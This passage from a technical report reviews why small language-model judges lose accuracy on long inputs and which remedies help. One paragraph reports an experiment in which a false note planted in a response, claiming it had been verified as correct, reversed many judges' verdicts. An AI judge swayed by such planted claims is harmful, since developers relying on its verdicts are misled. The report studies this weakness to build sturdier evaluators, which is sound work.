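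Accuracy scores can also count rejected inputs as wrong answers without showing that they were rejected. In one test that Duan and colleagues used, the model gets a long list of paired entries and is asked which value belongs to a certain key. Jev scored 74.5%. They also report the average error of its probabilities, measured only on valid replies, as 0.000, which is possible only if Jev was right, and almost certain, every time it replied. The other 25.5% must be inputs that produced no valid reply.

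### Finding the evidence is the easier part

Length and position still affect models that choose from a fixed list of options. Duan and colleagues tested Jev and two large generative models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, on questions about long texts. On LongBench, a collection of long-document tasks, Jev's accuracy fell from 93.5% on texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5% on texts of around 20,000. All three models also lost accuracy between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens on two other tests, BABILong and NoLiMa-MC.

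In BABILong, the researchers divided the text into five equal parts and identified which part contained the evidence sentence. All three models did worst when it was in the middle part, where Jev was right 80.4% of the time. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al.) reports the same U-shaped pattern. None of the three models is known to be small, and they were answering questions, not judging answers. A small judge probably has the same weakness, since Gemma-3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B were also sensitive to position when they answered questions, but these results don't show how much position would affect its judgments.

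Duan and colleagues compared small and large models on other long documents, which averaged over 10,000 tokens. The Kev models are useful here because they come in four sizes. The table compares their accuracy on long documents with their accuracy on short questions of general knowledge and reasoning, which average about 350 tokens. The last two columns show results for two of the long tasks: finding the paragraph that matches a description, and assigning a question to the right category (TREC).

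| Model | Parameters | Short questions | All long tasks | Finding a paragraph | TREC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-0.8B | 0.8 billion | 53.8% | 30.6% | 28.5% | 13.0% |
| Kev-4B | 4 billion | 72.2% | 82.0% | 99.0% | 67.0% |
| Kev-9B | 9 billion | 74.1% | 82.8% | 99.0% | 78.5% |
| Kev-27B | 27 billion | 78.8% | 90.9% | 100% | 86.0% |

The largest difference in reliability is between models with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters. Kev-0.8B did poorly on long documents, partly because those tasks have many answer options. The paragraph task has 30, so a random guess is right about 3% of the time. Above 4 billion parameters, the gains from size were only slightly larger on long documents than on short questions.

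Kev-4B found the right paragraph almost every time, but its accuracy was close to chance when choosing between two responses to a text of similar length. Although the two studies used different texts and possibly different versions of the model, the contrast suggests that Kev-4B can find a passage in a long text but often fails to use it to decide which response is better. Llama-3.1-8B had a similar problem in the experiments by Du, Tian and colleagues.

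### Long answers and elaborate ones

Long responses can also make a judge's input long. RM-Bench, another test in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, pairs good and bad responses written in plainer or more elaborate styles. Kev-4B was right 87.6% of the time when the better response was the more elaborate one and 61.6% of the time when it was the plainer one, a drop of 26.0 points. The drop for GPT-5.6 without reasoning was 11.3 points.

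Smaller models were more easily misled by an elaborate bad response in both pairs of sibling models. Clef-flash, with 9 billion parameters, lost 33.1 points and Clef, with 27 billion, lost 25.6. Pplx-flash, with 4.5 billion, lost 28.9 and pplx-decider, with 27 billion, lost 23.3. But Haiku 5.5 lost 19.2 points, so a preference for elaborate answers is not confined to small judges.

Extra words alone seem to matter much less. In another test, CALM, researchers lengthened the worse response in each pair. Kev-4B kept its verdict in 99% of cases, slightly more often than the large judges did. The padding may have had so little effect because the pairs were fairly easy, as Kev-4B was right on 89.3% of them before any change. Another possible explanation is that an elaborate response persuades the judge by seeming more thorough, which padding doesn't achieve.

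### Records of web agents

Kev-4B did better on AgentRewardBench, a test with 292 expert-labeled records of software agents carrying out tasks on websites. The agent succeeded in 32% of the records. The judge received the goal, the list of steps and the text of the final web page, and returned the probability that the agent had succeeded.

A common way to score such probabilities is to pick a successful and a failed record at random and measure how often the judge gives the successful one the higher probability. Guessing would score 0.5. Kev-4B scored 0.887, close to Haiku 5.5 (0.874) and GPT-5.6 without reasoning (0.907). It scored significantly below Opus 5.5 (0.933), though the difference is small for a judge of its size.

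Turning a ranking into verdicts requires a cutoff. *To Jev or Not to Jev* treated every probability above 50% as a verdict of success. At that cutoff, Kev-4B recognized 88.0% of the successes, but only 65.3% of its success verdicts were right. When the cutoff was raised so that 81.8% were right, it recognized only 29.3% of the successes. GPT-5.6 with reasoning recognized 65.2% of the successes with about the same share of its success verdicts right.

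Kev-4B was also about as good as the large judges at detecting when an agent kept repeating itself. But it never gave a probability above 42.5% that the agent had caused unwanted side effects, so at the same cutoff it missed all 19 cases. The large judges were also poor at detecting side effects. A side effect may appear in a single step, so a judge could easily miss it in a long text, unlike a loop, which runs through much of the record.

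The experimenter shortened these records before judging, keeping at most 400 characters of the agent's reasoning per step and at most 12,000 characters (perhaps 3,000 tokens) of the final page. The good results may therefore depend on a script having already removed much of the distracting text, as in the PayPal system described by Weng and colleagues.

### Irrelevant context that does little harm

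The clearest evidence that added text does not always distract a judge comes from the 13 safety judges in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*. Many of the requests they judged contained slang or referred to recent events, and the researchers had written a short explanation for each. To create irrelevant context, they shuffled the explanations so that the judge received one written for a different request. F1 did not drop notably.

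On 194 English requests with terms from after July 2024, the right explanation raised F1 by an average of 0.06, so the judges used at least some of the text outside the request.

This result fits the earlier experiments better than it first appears. A misplaced explanation is short, contradicts nothing and contains no argument for a verdict, so there is little reason to expect it to do much harm. The result doesn't show how thousands of tokens of such text would affect an evaluator. Also, one of the models the study describes as smaller is a Llama with 70 billion parameters, five times the upper limit for a small model in this report.

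This stability also had a drawback in the study, because the judges often failed to change their verdicts when given a different definition of "safe". A judge that relies on what it learned in training is hard to distract with a stray remark, but it may also disregard a developer's instructions or evidence that contradicts its training.

### Size, training or output format?

Kev-4B could be worse than GPT-5.6 on long inputs because it is small, because of its training, or because it has to give a verdict without writing anything. Comparing models that differ in only one of these respects would separate the explanations, and a few comparisons come close.

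Larger decision models were not reliably more accurate on LongRewardBench. On inputs of 8,000 tokens or more, Kev-4B was right 57% of the time, compared with 54% for Clef, which has 27 billion parameters, and 52% for DReX v2.0, which has 35 billion. The two pplx models are a better comparison because they come from the same developer. The version with 4.5 billion parameters was right on 70.1% of the inputs for which it returned a verdict, and the version with 27 billion was right on 70.8% of all inputs. The smaller pplx model shares a base family with Kev-4B but did somewhat better, which suggests that training explains part of the difference.

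Model size made a clearer difference in a test by Duan and colleagues that used shorter texts. The model had to choose between a response that the source supported and one with invented details. The responses were answers to questions, replies in a dialogue, or summaries of a document. Summaries probably have the longest inputs, although no input exceeds about 2,300 tokens. The table compares two Qwen models that write a verdict, either immediately or after reasoning, with the decision models built from them.

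| Model | Parameters | Answers | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, no reasoning | 4 billion | 80.0% | 77.5% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 27 billion | 89.0% | 83.5% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, reasoning | 4 billion | 94.0% | 90.5% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | 27 billion | 96.5% | 93.5% | 84.5% |
| SII-Decision-4B | 4 billion | 94.0% | 87.0% | 74.0% |
| SII-Decision-27B | 27 billion | 96.0% | 92.0% | 82.0% |

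In all three formats, the larger model's advantage was greatest on summaries, where it ranged from 8 to 13 points. On answers to questions, it was only 2 to 2.5 points for the decision models and for the models that reasoned first. This is consistent with small judges having more trouble with longer texts, but summaries may also be harder to judge for other reasons. Each figure comes from 200 items. The two Qwen models also belong to different generations, so the larger one may have benefited from newer training as well as its size. The Kev models don't fit the pattern. On summaries, Kev-4B scored 77.5% and Kev-27B scored 74.0%, though this difference is small enough to be chance.

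The table also gives evidence that the output format is not the main problem. On summaries, SII-Decision-4B scored about the same as Qwen3.5-4B did after reasoning, and 8 points higher than Qwen3.5-4B did when it wrote its verdict without reasoning. Some of that 8-point gap may come from badly formatted replies, which Duan and colleagues counted as wrong. In another test, on rating harmful behavior, Qwen3.5-4B without reasoning gave a valid rating only 70 times out of 103.

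Reasoning does matter for harder judgments. On the short pairs of JudgeBench, Qwen3.5-4B scored 84.0% with reasoning and 65.6% without it, close to Kev-4B's 66.6%. It is less clear whether reasoning helps with long inputs. On the 216 long inputs, GPT-5.6 scored 81.0% without reasoning and 81.9% with it. Reasoning might still help a small judge, because a large model may already do without reasoning what a small one can do only by writing out the steps.

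Susceptibility to misleading text also depends on more than size. *To Jev or Not to Jev* describes an experiment in which the worse response ended with a false note to the evaluator, claiming that the response had been verified as correct. The note reversed 77.3% of the verdicts that Qwen3.5-4B had got right without it, compared with 32.2% for Kev-4B and 2.3% for GPT-5.6. Qwen3.5-4B and Kev-4B have the same size and base, so the difference between them must come from training, output format or both. Among the Kev models, the share was 23% at 0.8 billion parameters, 32% at 4 billion and 36% at 9 billion, so the larger versions were no more resistant to the note.

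None of these comparisons isolates the cause of Kev-4B's drop at 8,000 tokens, because the experimenter tested Qwen3.5-4B and the other sizes of Kev only on short inputs. Running Qwen3.5-4B on the same 216 long inputs, with and without reasoning, would help. If it stayed near 78% without reasoning, size could not explain the drop, and Kev-4B's training or output format would be the likely cause. If it fell as far as Kev-4B but recovered with reasoning, a developer could keep the small judge and allow it time to reason.

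## What makes a small evaluator less distractible?

A developer might reduce distraction by giving a small judge time to reason, shortening what it reads, breaking the task into steps, changing how the model calculates attention, or choosing a larger or differently trained judge. Most of the evidence comes from models that answer questions or search for documents. Models gave verdicts only in the tests of prompts, judge size and critics, and in one older method for judging debates.

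### Removing text

A filter that deletes irrelevant passages removes distractors and also shortens the input. Gao and colleagues separated the two effects in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using two kinds of input, each 131,000 tokens long. In the first, 80% of the distractors were hard and the rest were random Wikipedia passages, and they gradually removed only the hard ones. The second had the opposite mix, and they removed only the random ones. The table shows roughly how many tokens of hard distractors remained at each step.

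| Total length | Left when removing hard distractors | Left when removing random passages |
|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 105,000 (80%) | 26,000 (20%) |
| 110,000 | 84,000 (76%) | 26,000 (24%) |
| 89,000 | 63,000 (71%) | 26,000 (29%) |
| 69,000 | 43,000 (62%) | 26,000 (38%) |
| 47,000 | 21,000 (44%) | 26,000 (56%) |
| 27,000 | 800 (3%) | 26,000 (97%) |

As the input was shortened to 47,000 tokens, accuracy rose by nearly the same amount with both procedures, although one had removed four fifths of the hard distractors and the other had removed none. The results differed only in the last step, when the evaluator answered more accurately with the first procedure's input, which had almost no hard distractors left.

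Gao and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit of filtering comes from the shorter input. In another test, they removed hard and random distractors in proportion, keeping the share of hard ones at 20%, 50% or 80%. Accuracy rose along much the same curve in all three cases. However, the random passages were ordinary prose, which had already lowered both models' accuracy more than repeated filler did. The experiment therefore shows that deleting ordinary prose helps, but not that deleting meaningless filler would help as much.

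Unless a filter removes nearly all the hard distractors, it only shortens the input. The 800 tokens left at the last step hold five to eight passages. Gao and colleagues consider such thorough filtering hard in practice, and recommend that the search step return fewer, more relevant passages.

Liu instead advises resolving conflicting statements before shortening the text. This advice is inferred from the secret code experiment, and Liu did not test it. Most of Liu's models could ignore the neutral filler, so shortening it could do little to help. Liu's competing statements often contradicted the evidence, whereas Gao and colleagues' hard distractors only shared the question's subject. Liu also used smaller models and shorter inputs than Gao and colleagues did.

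Both experiments suggest that removing harmful passages helps most when only a few are left. In Liu's results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the first rival statement lowered the correct code's probability more than all the later ones combined, so removing most of the rivals would help much less than removing the last one left.

In a debate, though, the judge has to resolve the conflict. A script could filter out the speeches for Curie only if it were already given the answer, that Röntgen won the prize. It could more safely remove repetition, for example when three speakers quote the same biography.

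Any filter may also discard the evidence. If the evidence survives in a share *q* of the inputs, accuracy after filtering is roughly

*q* × *A* + (1 − *q*) × *c*

where *A* is the judge's accuracy on short inputs with the evidence and *c* its accuracy without it. Take the judge from the earlier worked example, which was right 90% of the time on bare questions and 75% after a debate. If it guesses between two options whenever the evidence is missing, a filter that restores its short-input accuracy pays off as long as the evidence survives in more than 62.5% of cases. But a judge that checks whether documents support an answer won't guess. Without the supporting passage, it will reject a good answer, so *c* may be close to zero for such answers, and the evidence would have to survive in more than 83% of cases.

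### Reciting the evidence before answering

A model can also filter its own input. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du and colleagues first asked the model to copy out the relevant information from a long input. They then gave it a new, short prompt containing only the copied text and the question. The new prompt is important because it removes the long text before the model works out its answer.

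They tested this on Mistral-7B, with 7 billion parameters, using school arithmetic problems with essays inserted between the evidence and the question:

| Tokens of essays | Right when answering directly | Right when reciting first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.6% | 76.2% |
| 3,750 | 49.3% | 71.4% |
| 7,500 | 43.4% | 66.7% |
| 15,000 | 41.6% | 69.1% |
| 26,250 | 35.5% | 66.7% |

At the longest length, reciting raised accuracy by 31.2 points. It also raised accuracy by 5.6 points when there were no essays, so about 26 points of the gain are specific to long inputs.

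This was an easy case, because the evidence was a single block at the start of the prompt, surrounded by essays unrelated to arithmetic. Du and colleagues also tried the method on two sets of document questions from RULER, a test of long inputs, where GPT-4o, a much larger model, gained at most 4 points. They didn't publish the results for the open models, explaining that these models failed to find the right text and so did worse than when they answered directly. For a developer using a small judge on realistic documents, that explanation is as important as the results in the table.

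At the prices used earlier, the method adds less than half a cent to the 6.4 cents for a 32,000-token transcript when the evaluator copies out 300 tokens and reads them again in a short prompt.

Nobody in that study used recitation for judging. It might suit a judge like Kev-4B, which was much better at finding a paragraph than at comparing two responses to a long text. Kev-4B can't write out the paragraph, but it can choose one from a list, and a script could then pass the chosen paragraph to a second, shorter prompt. In a debate, a judge that recites only the passages it finds convincing may copy the false speaker's case and leave out the reply, so the prompt should ask for the main claim and the supporting evidence from each side.

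### Judging in parts, and judging repeatedly

Another way to shorten each step is to judge a debate one speech at a time. The Debatrix system (Liang et al., 2024) analyzes each speech in order and carries its notes forward to the final verdict. Liang and colleagues reported that its verdicts matched actual debate outcomes better than those of a language model that judged the debate directly. Debatrix also assessed several aspects of each debate separately, so the division into speeches may not explain all of the gain. The models of that time are now old, and the method needs at least one judge call per speech.

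In the first work on irrelevant sentences in arithmetic problems, Shi and colleagues found in 2023 that two remedies helped. One was telling the model to ignore irrelevant information, and the other was sampling several solutions and taking the most common answer. Both remedies need a new test on a current small evaluator, because the models in that study are now obsolete and were solving problems rather than judging solutions.

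Repeated sampling can also make a judge less accurate, because a majority vote favors whichever verdict the judge is more likely to give. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time on a certain kind of question, and its errors vary from run to run. The majority of five verdicts, which take five times the compute of one, will then be right about 84% of the time. But if a persuasive speaker has lowered the judge's chance of being right to 45%, the majority will be right only 41% of the time.

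### A larger judge, a simpler prompt or a critic

An instruction meant to protect a judge from misleading arguments can make the judge perform worse. In the programming experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the original prompt told the judge to work through an example itself and to treat the proposer's defense as biased. It also told the judge to reject a solution only with a concrete input on which it failed, and to lean toward "correct" when in doubt. When the judge rejected a solution that both debaters considered correct, it tended to invent counterexamples, often with arithmetic mistakes, and to trust them over both debaters.

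Elasky and colleagues removed all four instructions and tried a larger judge. They reran only the final verdicts on nearly 1,000 problems, so the judges in each row read the same text. The table shows macro-F1 multiplied by 100. Macro-F1 balances performance on correct and incorrect solutions.

| What the judge read | 35 billion, original prompt | 35 billion, simpler prompt | 122 billion, original prompt | 122 billion, simpler prompt |
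|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 66.1 | 74.6 | 80.1 | 78.8 |
| Solution and its defense | 69.2 | 77.4 | 80.5 | 82.0 |
| Solution and one critique | 84.6 | 84.7 | 84.7 | 84.6 |
| Full debate | 83.3 | 84.7 | 83.7 | 83.9 |

Without a critic, the larger judge brought gains of 11 to 14 points and the simpler prompt about 8 points. The two gains overlap, since the simpler prompt made little difference to the larger judge. With a critic, neither change mattered much.

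Giving the smaller judge a single critique improved results more than replacing it with the 122-billion-parameter model. That larger model wrote the critique, so this arrangement still requires running it, but it was apparently more useful as a critic than as a judge. Elasky and colleagues note that the prompts may explain part of the difference, because the original judge prompt encouraged more suspicion of the solution than the critic's prompt did.

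The table provides little evidence about small judges, since both models far exceed 14 billion parameters. The researchers also tried replacing Qwen3-4B with the newer Qwen3.5-4B, in a version compressed to 4 bits per parameter. The newer model got stuck repeating itself so often that they discarded the results. A critic had brought no benefit with Qwen3-4B.

The simpler prompt also failed with a different judge, gpt-oss-20B, which has about 20 billion parameters. It lowered macro-F1 by 2.4 to 6.9 points, depending on what the judge read. In full debates, the share of readable verdicts fell from over 99% to 87%. The deleted instructions had apparently helped this model keep to the required format, so some of the macro-F1 loss may be due to formatting errors rather than worse judgment.

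### Training with many distractors

A model may learn to ignore distractors if its training problems contain them. Yang and colleagues trained five versions of Llama-3.2-1B on 30,000 arithmetic problems each, varying the number of distractors in the problems. For two-step problems, "few" means up to two distractors, "some" means three or four, and "many" means five or more. The last column covers problems of 16 to 22 steps, longer than any in training.

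| Distractors in training | No distractors in test | Distractors in test | Longer problems with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 35.9% | 13.2% |
| Few | 67.3% | 64.8% | 6.9% |
| Some | 69.4% | 65.8% | 7.2% |
| Many | 82.3% | 78.0% | 18.6% |
| A mixture | 78.1% | 73.2% | 15.3% |

Training with many distractors reduced the accuracy gap between clean and distracting problems from 46 points to 4, without lowering accuracy on clean ones. Training with only a few was a poor compromise because it lowered accuracy on clean problems by about 15 points. Yang and colleagues also found that the model was more robust when they trained all of its parameters than when they used LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources because it trains only a small set of added parameters.

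These gains may not carry over to judging. The same program generated the training and test problems from the same sentence templates, so the model may have learned to recognize that program's distractors. The improvement was also narrow, as the low scores on longer problems show. A developer could still copy this approach by embedding questions with known verdicts in long documents or debates and training the judge to give the same verdict as on the question alone. The test should then use documents and debaters that did not appear in training.

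Yang and colleagues also added a guided search. The model proposes several next steps, and a second model scores each partial solution. The search continues from the best ones until it reaches an answer. The researchers trained the scoring model to recognize solutions spoiled by irrelevant quantities or arithmetic mistakes.

The search's largest gain was 6.3 points on the longer problems, where it raised the accuracy of the version trained with some distractors from 7.2% to 13.5%. The version trained with many distractors improved from 18.6% to 24.2% on longer problems and from 78.0% to 79.5% on ordinary ones. The version trained without distractors gained only half a point on ordinary problems, so the search could not replace training with distractors. The search also requires a second model, generates many steps that are discarded, and cannot be used if the judge returns only a verdict.

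### Training the model to attend to the content

In *FocuSFT*, Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2026) argue that concentrating attention on the first few tokens of an input also weakens training, because the model hardly attends to the content of the long examples it learns from. In one example of 4,096 tokens, ordinary fine-tuning left 30.1% of the attention on five opening tokens and 13.5% on the instructions and tool results that made up the content.

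Before each training update, the method attaches a small set of temporary parameters to the model and adjusts them twice on the current example to capture what in that example helps produce the right response. It then updates the model's permanent parameters with the temporary ones still attached, and discards the temporary ones. During training, context tokens can also attend to later parts of the context, which they normally can't. This removes the special position of the first tokens, which are otherwise the only ones visible to every other token.

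With this method, the content's share of attention in that example rose from 13.5% to 41.4%. Pei and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-7B (7 billion parameters) on 3,000 records of software agents, then tested the model on BABILong:

| Training | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 70.2% | 62.6% | 47.4% | 33.2% |
| Two-way attention only | 65.4% | 57.6% | 46.0% | 33.0% |
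| Temporary parameters only | 82.4% | 72.6% | 56.6% | 39.0% |
| Both | 84.4% | 72.8% | 57.6% | 42.8% |

The new method improved accuracy substantially, with gains at every length, but this doesn't mean that the model resists long inputs better. Between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, accuracy fell by about 42 points after the new method, compared with 37 after ordinary fine-tuning. Without a score on the facts alone, without distracting text, it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from better handling of distraction. At 16,000 tokens, accuracy rose by 12 points on questions that needed two facts and by 30 on questions that required understanding the order of events, but fell by 5 on questions about a single fact.

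The change in attention explains less than it seems to. Pei and colleagues credit two-way attention with removing the concentration on the first tokens, but two-way attention alone lowered accuracy. They measured the 41.4% on one example during training, not while the finished model was answering questions. The method lengthens training by 71%, from about 28 minutes to 49 on eight graphics cards, but requires no extra computation when the model is used.

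### Changing the attention calculation

A developer could change the softmax itself instead of retraining the model to attend differently. Gao and colleagues tried the simplest version on Llama-3.1-8B. They divided every attention score by 0.9, which widens the gaps between scores by about 11% and should favor the evidence. Accuracy fell at every share of hard distractors. They suggest that the model had adapted to the usual calculation during training, so changing it afterwards disrupted more than it helped.

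A more elaborate version widens the gaps only as the input grows. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, 2026) studied it in a 0.6-billion-parameter search model. The model reads up to 10,000 documents, about a million tokens, and writes the number of the one that answers a question. On one set of web-search questions, it picked the right document 95.8% of the time from 500 documents, but only 0.2% from 10,000. In one layer, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01 as the number of documents grew.

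Suppose each document is a single token and the right one scores 8 points above each of the others. Under the attention formula given earlier, the right document gets a 0.86 share of the attention among 500 documents and 0.23 among 10,000. The length-aware softmax multiplies the scores by the logarithm of the number of documents, so the gap grows with that number. A gap of 8 points with 500 documents becomes 11.9 with 10,000, and the right document's share is then 0.93 instead of 0.23.

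Gollapudi and colleagues combined this with sparse attention, in which some of the middle layers attend to only a limited number of documents. Together, the two changes raised accuracy with 10,000 documents from 0.2% to 20.0%. This is about the same as a conventional search model built from the same base (20.2%), but the modified model still picks the wrong document four times out of five. On LIMIT, a test that is difficult for conventional search models, the modified model scored 13.5% and the conventional one 2.9%.

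A judge that reads a single debate has far fewer tokens to process, so it probably has less to gain. The length-aware softmax also can't help when a rival statement scores as high as the evidence, because it multiplies the gap between their scores, which is zero. If the rival scores higher, the softmax increases its lead. Sparse attention has the same weakness as a filter, since a layer may leave out the document that contains the evidence. Both remedies require access to the model's internal calculations, which rules out most hosted models.

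### Checking a remedy on one's own judge

Since so few of these results come from small judges, a developer has to test a remedy on the judge and the inputs in question. A reasonable order is:

1. Measure the judge's accuracy on short inputs that contain the evidence, with the options in both orders. If it barely beats a constant answer, it needs replacing, because removing distractions can't give it an ability it lacks.
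2. Run the paired test, with the same questions inside real transcripts and inside neutral filler of equal length. If filler causes most of the errors, try shortening the input or reciting the evidence. If the speakers' arguments cause them, a critic or a larger judge is more promising.
3. Add one remedy at a time and keep the instructions, reasoning budget and output format otherwise the same.
4. Repeat the comparison on questions that played no part in choosing the remedy. Among five useless remedies, the luckiest will often seem to gain a point or two.

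The third step should include short inputs as well as long ones. Otherwise, a remedy that improves the judge overall will look as if it specifically reduces distraction, as recitation partly would have in the test of Mistral-7B. General improvement is also useful, but the developer can't tell from it whether the judge will handle a transcript twice as long.

Some remedies need their own checks. For a filter or a recitation, the developer should count how often the evidence remains in the output. For a critic, Elasky and colleagues recommend testing beforehand whether it is better than the judge alone at telling right answers from wrong ones, and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. Checking for verification requires reading the judge's replies. For their programming tasks, they reviewed about 20 replies for each combination of right or wrong solution and right or wrong verdict.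 If a judge returns only a verdict, the developer can instead give it deliberately false critiques and count how often it accepts them.
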